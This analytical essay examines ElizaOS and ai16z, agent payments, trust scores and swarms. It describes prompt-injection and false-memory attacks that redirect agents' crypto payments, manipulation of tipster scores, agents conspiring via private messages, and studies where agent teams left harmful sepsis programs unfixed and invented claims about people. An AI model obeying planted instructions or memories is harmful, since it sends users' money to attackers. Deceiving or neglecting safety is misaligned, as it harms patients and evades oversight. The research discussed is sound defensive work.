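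No court ruled on any of this. Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project couldn't afford to fight it, so it settled by giving a group of holders the rest of its treasury and its remaining funds. As of 5 August, Castro had found no public filings that gave the settlement terms, only Walters's own account. Walters also said he once had $25 million in his wallet and "ran it to 0" instead of selling. Even if that is true, the insider-trading allegations mainly concerned other people's wallets.

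The lawsuit used up what was left of the treasury, but it didn't cause the collapse. In early April the market value was about $5.5 million, already more than 99% below the peak (ElizaOS, 2026). Walters had also announced the closure of Eliza Labs before Burwick Law filed the case.

### What he gave up

When he declared the token dead in August, Walters promised no buybacks and no further support from the foundation. His reasons were mostly about the people around the token. He described a culture of constant complaints and gambling, and said that holders ignored the team's software because the price was falling. He had also developed a frozen shoulder and other health problems from overwork. He said he would return to crypto only when its culture matured. He also vowed never to let a token near Eliza again, but the vow may have been less firm than that, because Le quotes the sentence with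 "maybe" at the end. However, a chatbot had polished Le's article, and The Block quotes the sentence without that word.

With this vow, Walters gave up his method for sharing ownership, which leaves no way for the collective billionaire to be collectively owned. In late 2024 he had said that nobody, including him, should own what he and others were building, and that anyone who bought a token was a shareholder just as he was. Now he was starting again with intellectual property that he owned, and he offered the old token holders no stake in it. Anyone can still use the open-source code, but that doesn't pay them a monthly income.

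The rest of his argument doesn't depend on the token. Agents can still have wallets, automation can still take jobs, and a community could own agents through a cooperative or ordinary company shares. Cooperatives and shares would give members legal rights to vote or receive profits, which agent tokens rarely did, according to a Motley Fool commentary in Webull's *An AI Agent Token Once Worth $2.4 Billion*. But they would be slower to set up and harder to sell to strangers around the world, and Walters was drawn to tokens in large part because they were easy to sell. His new programme pays contributors a wage from a pool of $10,000 a month, in USDC, a stablecoin whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar, but gives them no share of the project.

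### Whether agents need crypto to pay

Ben Horowitz of a16z argues that crypto is the natural money for AI agents, according to a16z's page for a February 2026 podcast. He invests in crypto, so he gains if people agree. Qureshi, another crypto investor, argues that what makes crypto unpleasant for people makes it convenient for programs. "Our bad UX is their good UX," he says. Even after ten years he finds it frightening to sign a large transaction, but software has no trouble with long addresses and unforgiving code.

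The best reply is that every agent has an owner, and most owners can open a bank account. The Discord moderation service that Walters imagined could charge its $10 a month to a customer's card. An agent that buys things could use a card with a spending limit. If someone tricked the agent, the bank might recover the money, whereas blockchain payments normally can't be reversed.

Crypto has a clearer advantage when programs pay each other fractions of a cent, because card fees would exceed the payment, or when an owner has no access to a bank. Even in these cases, a dollar stablecoin is enough. Horowitz's argument therefore supports giving agents wallets much more than it supports projects issuing their own tokens.

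Some of this activity already exists. Bankless describes Imagine, whose agents make images and videos and take payment through x402, a system that lets software pay for a web request with stablecoins. It also describes Reveel, a payments agent inside chat messages, with more than 250,000 users and over $180 million in annualized volume. That volume doesn't measure what agents earn. If a person asks Reveel to send a friend $50, the agent carries out a payment without earning anything. Wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make activity look higher, can also inflate volume. Two wallets with one owner can send the same dollar between them 1,000 times and record $1,000 of payments without selling anything.

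Fees from unrelated customers are a better test of whether agents earn a living. Eliza Labs tried to collect such fees in early 2026. According to ElizaOS's *Eliza Labs Restructuring and Revenue Focus*, it charged 2% on bets on duels between agents, plus 1% of winnings, and 1% on trades at an automated trading desk. Walters announced the company's closure seven weeks after the restructuring, with revenue below target. That was too short a time to judge the products a failure, but they made their money from betting and trading, whereas in 2024 he had described agents as counsellors and helpers.

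Microsoft researchers tested agents as customers in 2025 with Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 sold for businesses. With ideal search results, the best models made nearly the best purchases available. However, all the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so a quick reply gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Walters's argument depends on agents rewarding the most useful seller. Newer models may shop more carefully, but if they don't, agents that buy from other agents will reward the fastest seller instead.

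## Swarms, trust and human control

Walters expected agents to direct one another as well as trade. In the late-2024 interview that BlockBeats translated, he said the first swarms were about to awaken and his team would start testing on Discord that night. In his design, every agent has an operator, either a person or another agent, whose instructions it can accept or refuse. People can join a swarm too, because the instructions are in ordinary language. Walters expected popular AI characters to lead factions, and he thought one leader could direct a thousand agents as capable as itself.

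Leaders make a large swarm practical. ai16z's notes on the November 2024 group discussion mention simulations of more than 10,000 agents and the problem of how quickly lines of communication multiply. A group of 1,000 agents has 499,500 communicating pairs if every agent can message every other, but only 999 if all instructions pass through one leader. However, anyone who takes over that leader can send orders to all the others, which weakens the protection against capture that Walters wanted from having many agents. Each agent still has the right to refuse an order, but he didn't explain how it would recognize one it ought to refuse.

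### Talking where people can watch

Walters preferred that agents use public social media rather than separate protocols, partly because existing platforms were simpler to use and he thought a truly intelligent agent should be able to work with people there. He also saw public platforms as a safeguard for swarms. People could ban agents that misbehaved, and the agents couldn't conspire against humans, he said, because humans could monitor them.

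However, he also said that the agents would use direct messages. The public can't read those, so agents could conspire there. Even public posts may be too numerous to check. If 1,000 agents each post once a minute, they produce 1.44 million posts a day. A person who reads one post every five seconds for eight hours gets through 5,760, so reading them all would take 250 people. In practice, other AI agents would do most of the monitoring. The power to ban also belongs to the platform, and X has banned Walters himself.

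He later moved towards the separate protocols he had opposed. His prediction game, Babylon, was to use one called A2A for messages between agents, according to Bankless' *Babylon and the Race for Predictive Intelligence*. Capilnean's *Open Agents, Open Future with Shaw Walters*, a podcast interview, covers why such communication needs shared standards. People can still inspect messages sent over a separate protocol if someone publishes the logs, but they no longer come across the agents' conversations by chance.

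### The world mind

When the host asked whether a big enough swarm could overtake companies worth billions or trillions of dollars, Walters said yes. He said everyone is already an agent of a "world mind", and he compared it to the human body. Cells were once independent organisms, but some swallowed others, came to depend on them and eventually formed bodies whose parts share resources. He thought people and agents could form a larger body in the same way, and hadn't yet mainly because they lacked good coordination tools.

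But a body also needs its cells to have a common interest. Nearly all of them carry the same genes, which reach the next generation only if the body reproduces, so cells gain little by competing with each other. Agents with different owners have no such common interest, and Walters wants them to compete for money. They are more like the residents of a city, who want different things and cooperate partly because they have contracts, police and reputations. Walters's "marketplace of trust" was an attempt to supply the reputations.

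### How a tip becomes a score

ai16z's AI investor needed to know whose tips to follow. Walters thought that DAOs often trusted people for the wrong reason, because they held the DAO's token. A good trader sells near the top and may hold none. He wanted to judge traders only on their results. Some members of the group chat recommended tokens they had never bought, and the AI couldn't see their wallets, so it had to work out what would have happened if it had followed their advice.

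Suppose Ana recommends a token. The agent records the tip and the token's price, then opens a paper trade, a simulated purchase that uses no money. When the simulated trade closes, the agent records the profit or loss and updates Ana's score. The next time she recommends something, her score and the token's riskiness determine how much real money the agent spends on it, if any. ElizaOS's *Trust Engine*, a guide to an earlier version of the framework, gives this formula:

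Trust score = 100 × [0.30S + 0.20P + 0.20C + 0.15(1 − R) + 0.15T]

The table explains the letters and works through an invented example, assuming that each quantity runs from 0 to 1.

| Quantity | Meaning | Ana's value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Share of tips that succeeded | 0.8 | 24 |
| P | Average performance of the tokens | 0.6 | 12 |
| C | Consistency | 0.7 | 14 |
| R | Risk | 0.4 | 9 |
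| T | How recently she was active | 1.0 | 15 |
| Total | | | 74 |

The formula does not adjust for the number of tips a person has made. Someone whose only tip succeeded gets the full 30 points for success. Someone who was right 60 times out of 100 gets 18, although that record is much better evidence of skill.

Luck is therefore a serious problem. Suppose 1,024 people each make ten calls by flipping a coin. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so we should expect one perfect record. About five of that person's next ten calls will be right. A rising market makes this worse. If 80% of tokens are going up and people pick them at random, about 110 of the 1,024 will be right ten times in a row.

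A cheat could guarantee one account a perfect record by opening 1,024 accounts and having each make a different sequence of ten up-or-down calls. ai16z's *Trust Engine System*, an earlier guide, recommends limiting how often each person can give tips and checking their Telegram accounts and wallets. The limit doesn't stop anyone from opening more accounts, so the defence depends on the identity checks.

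The fairest test of the marketplace would be to record everyone's score on one day and then check whether the later tips of high scorers did better than those of low scorers. Walters seemed to accept that the scheme was still unproven. He hoped to use the same approach for governance and for paying developers, but said it had to work for investing first.

### Moving the price

A tipster can also change the result. The *Trust Engine* guide lists minimum requirements for a token, including 100 holders, $500 of daily trading and $1,000 of liquidity (roughly the value of the assets available to trade against). Its sample code enforces only the liquidity minimum, though it also runs a few checks for scams and suspicious trading.

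$1,000 is very little. Many crypto exchanges hold a pool of two assets and set the price by the ratio between them. If a pool holds $500 and another $500 worth of a token, a purchase of about $207 doubles the token's price. Someone could recommend the token, buy $207 worth and turn the paper trade into a 100% gain. If nobody else traded, they could then sell the tokens back and lose only the fees. With $1 million in the pool, doubling the price would take about $207,000.

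ai16z's guide has some protection against this. It flags tokens whose price more than doubles in a day or whose trading volume exceeds their total value, and it penalizes tipsters whose tokens turn out to be scams or suddenly collapse. These checks would catch crude manipulation but could miss a smaller push.

The danger grows when the AI starts to spend real money, because its purchases also raise the price. A trusted tipster could buy a token, recommend it and then sell it to the AI. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar risk for agents that read social media. An attacker uses many fake accounts to praise a token, waits for the agent to buy it and then sells.

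ElizaOS still offers both kinds of trust score. Its *Social Alpha Plugin* tracks positive and negative tips and scores their sources by past accuracy. Its *Trust (runtime)* describes a more general feature that scores people and other agents, and can require a minimum score for sensitive actions. A good record of picking tokens is poor evidence that someone should be allowed to run commands on a computer, so a developer who uses both features should keep the scores separate.

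### What a spending cap can do

A cap limits the damage when an agent trusts the wrong person. It works best when a smart contract enforces it, because the agent can't change the contract even if a user persuades it to try. The automated trading desk that Eliza Labs launched in 2026 needs this kind of cap. A customer might talk the agent into selling tokens far too cheaply, but a contract that holds the tokens can reject any sale above a set size or below a set price.

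However, a cap applies equally to honest and dishonest payments, so an attacker who finds a trick that works can repeat it until the agent reaches its daily limit. A cap also doesn't prevent harm that involves no payment, such as spreading false information.

### False memories

Patlan and colleagues, from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, tested how easily an attacker could misuse an ElizaOS agent's wallet. They gave an agent an account on X and some ether. When a stranger's reply asked for 0.001 ether, the agent sent it, first on a test network and then with real money. The researchers could stop this simple attack by marking outside text as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it.

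False memories were much harder to stop. ElizaOS kept one history for each agent across all its users and platforms, and gave parts of it to the model as context. The researchers planted a false record through Discord. When someone later asked the agent on X to make a payment, the agent sent the money to the researchers' address instead. The person who asked had no reason to suspect a problem.

To measure the weakness more widely, the researchers built CrAIBench, a benchmark with more than 500 attack cases and more than 150 tasks, including sending tokens, trading and voting in DAOs. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the multi-step tasks, with malicious instructions placed either in outside data or in memory. Sonnet 3.7 resisted almost all the attacks through outside data, but attacks through memory succeeded 55.1% of the time on the most advanced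 model tested.

That figure is the chance of success once a false memory is already in the model's context, where the researchers placed it for the benchmark. A real attacker would first have to plant the memory, and the agent would then have to retrieve it at the right moment, so the overall risk is lower. But an attacker can try many agents.

Warnings in the agent's instructions helped much less against false memories than against outside data. Requiring confirmation didn't solve the problem either. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, a summary for Princeton's AI Lab, d'Oleire Uquillas explains that the agent would ask for permission but still fill in the attacker's address. Confirmation helps only if the person notices that the address is wrong.

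Further training was the most effective defence. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with added false memories and 3,000 ordinary tasks. In a test of 121 attacks across 31 single-step tasks, the number of successful attacks fell from 103 to 2, and the model remained about as good at its normal work. This is an advantage of open weights, since an agent's owner can do such training without a lab's permission. But the researchers didn't show that it works on longer tasks, where an agent has more chances to go wrong.

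### Walters's reply

Walters responded on the news site Ars Technica in May 2025 that agents don't hold keys but call tools that do, with checks in between, and that controlling access to those tools makes the attack largely moot. He conceded that the problem would become harder once agents could control whole computers and write their own tools. Patlan answered in the same article that access controls based on a person's role don't stop the attack, because the false memory changes where the money goes when an authorized person starts a payment.

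Patlan is right about controls on who can make requests. Controls on where the money can go are more useful, because a list of approved addresses would block a payment to an unknown attacker. Patlan and colleagues consider such lists and object that they are cumbersome for people who often pay new addresses, and that an attacker might be able to edit them. These are good reasons not to use a list for everything, but they matter less for an agent that pays the same five suppliers every month.

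ElizaOS's signing service now offers such a list, but the operator has to fill it in. By default, the service requires human approval only above a threshold ten times the amount the researchers took. The newer trust scores help less, because they also concern who is asking. ElizaOS keeps them in the agent's ordinary storage, so an attacker who could edit that database might also be able to raise their own score.

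Newer models probably resist false memories better. The four models in the benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones did better, so 55.1% is a poor estimate for a model released in late 2026. Relying on the model alone would still be unwise, since ordinary code can check an address against a list and get the same answer every time.

### Babylon and a registry for agents

Walters meant Babylon partly as a way to study how agents behave when they can gain by deceiving each other. He told BlockchainGamer.biz that he wanted to see "how agents collaborate, collude, scam each other" and spread disinformation. Some of Babylon's markets settle within two hours, which gives agents quick results to learn from. Bankless describes a plan for the platform to start with its own agents and simulated markets, then admit anyone's agents, and finally connect to real markets.

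Studying deception in a game is much safer than waiting for it to happen with people's savings. But Walters also wanted to train the agents to be good at everything that goes on in crypto, and he hoped they could then trade in real markets. If agents win the game by lying, training on their results teaches agents to lie better. A safety study would need to measure deception separately from profit and keep the most deceptive agents out of real markets.

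The conference archive wrongly dates his talk *Babylon* to December 2026. The event it names, Devconnect in Argentina, took place in November 2025. The November date fits the game's code repository, where BabylonSocial planned a public launch for about 1 December 2025, but ElizaOS (2026) reported the launch on 20 March 2026. Walters announced the closure of Eliza Labs 23 days later, which left little time to learn much from the game.

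In the talk, he presented Babylon as a practical use of ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain. Bankless' *AI Prediction Arbiters* (2026) reports that the standard went live in late January 2026. It gives each agent a unique identity that any service can look up, and lets the agent carry its reputation between services. Without this, an honest agent has to build its reputation again in every new market, and a dishonest one can take people's money and disappear.

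The registry helps honest agents more than it stops dishonest ones. Owners have a reason to protect an agent with years of good reviews, but they can abandon one with terrible reviews and register another. Services can sensibly respond by giving new agents very little trust, but this makes it harder for newcomers to compete. Fake accounts can also write fake reviews, just as they can praise a token. The registry doesn't shut agents down, so each service still has to decide which ones to admit.

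### Do agents act on what they see?

If an open channel carries too many messages for people to read, its safety depends partly on agents noticing problems and acting on them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

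No program could meet both the safety and cost goals, so the agents had to choose between them. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 27 of those cases at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. Teams made more dangerous choices than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's behaviour is therefore hard to predict from how its model behaves alone.

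The researchers also gave teams a group chat that all nine agents could read and write in. This was the part of the experiment closest to Walters's open channel. The chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models, but not reliably across models and tasks. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either.

On the sepsis task, the main problem was that no agent took responsibility for the whole. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it would harm patients, and fix it when they did. These three differences accounted for 84% of the safety gap. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, who could change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

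The study shows that agents can see a problem and leave it alone, even when none of them is malicious. It doesn't show that public oversight by people fails, because all these agents used Claude models and shared a goal, and no human moderators were watching.

Agents in Walters's swarms would often have different owners as well. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied that situation in 77 scenarios, such as researchers sharing a computing budget and patients competing for appointments. They compared one agent serving everybody with a team of agents, one for each person. In the budget scenarios, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't.

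Communication helped a great deal there, but it didn't make up for having separate agents. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, where agents could already see shared notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without direct messages and 69.5% with them.

Sending a message also doesn't guarantee that it has any effect. In scenarios where personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, one user made a special request. Someone sent it to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but when that agent committed, it had the request in view only 47% to 67% of the time. Agents also invented claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs.

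Sharing information can even make identical agents coordinate worse. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents had nine jobs to complete and two places to send them, one with room for six and the other with room for two. When they all saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger place in all 24 runs, so they completed six jobs when eight were possible. This is another reason for a swarm to use different models.

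Walters could fairly reply that Paliskara and colleagues measured how well agents serve their users, whereas he wanted many agents mainly to prevent one party from controlling everything. A single agent that serves everybody may book appointments better but be far more dangerous if the wrong people control it.

The remedies are harder for him to accept. Adding a leader improved the results in the budget scenarios at every team size, and with instructions to put the most valuable work first, leaders helped teams of four and eight beat the single agent. But a swarm with many independent owners may never agree on a leader, and if it does, an attacker knows whom to target. Paliskara and colleagues also tested a rule that suits such a swarm better, in which the booking software would not complete an order until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases, the agent honoured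 the request in 73.1% of them with this rule and 45.5% without it. The rule needs no leader, but whoever runs the platform has to build it in.
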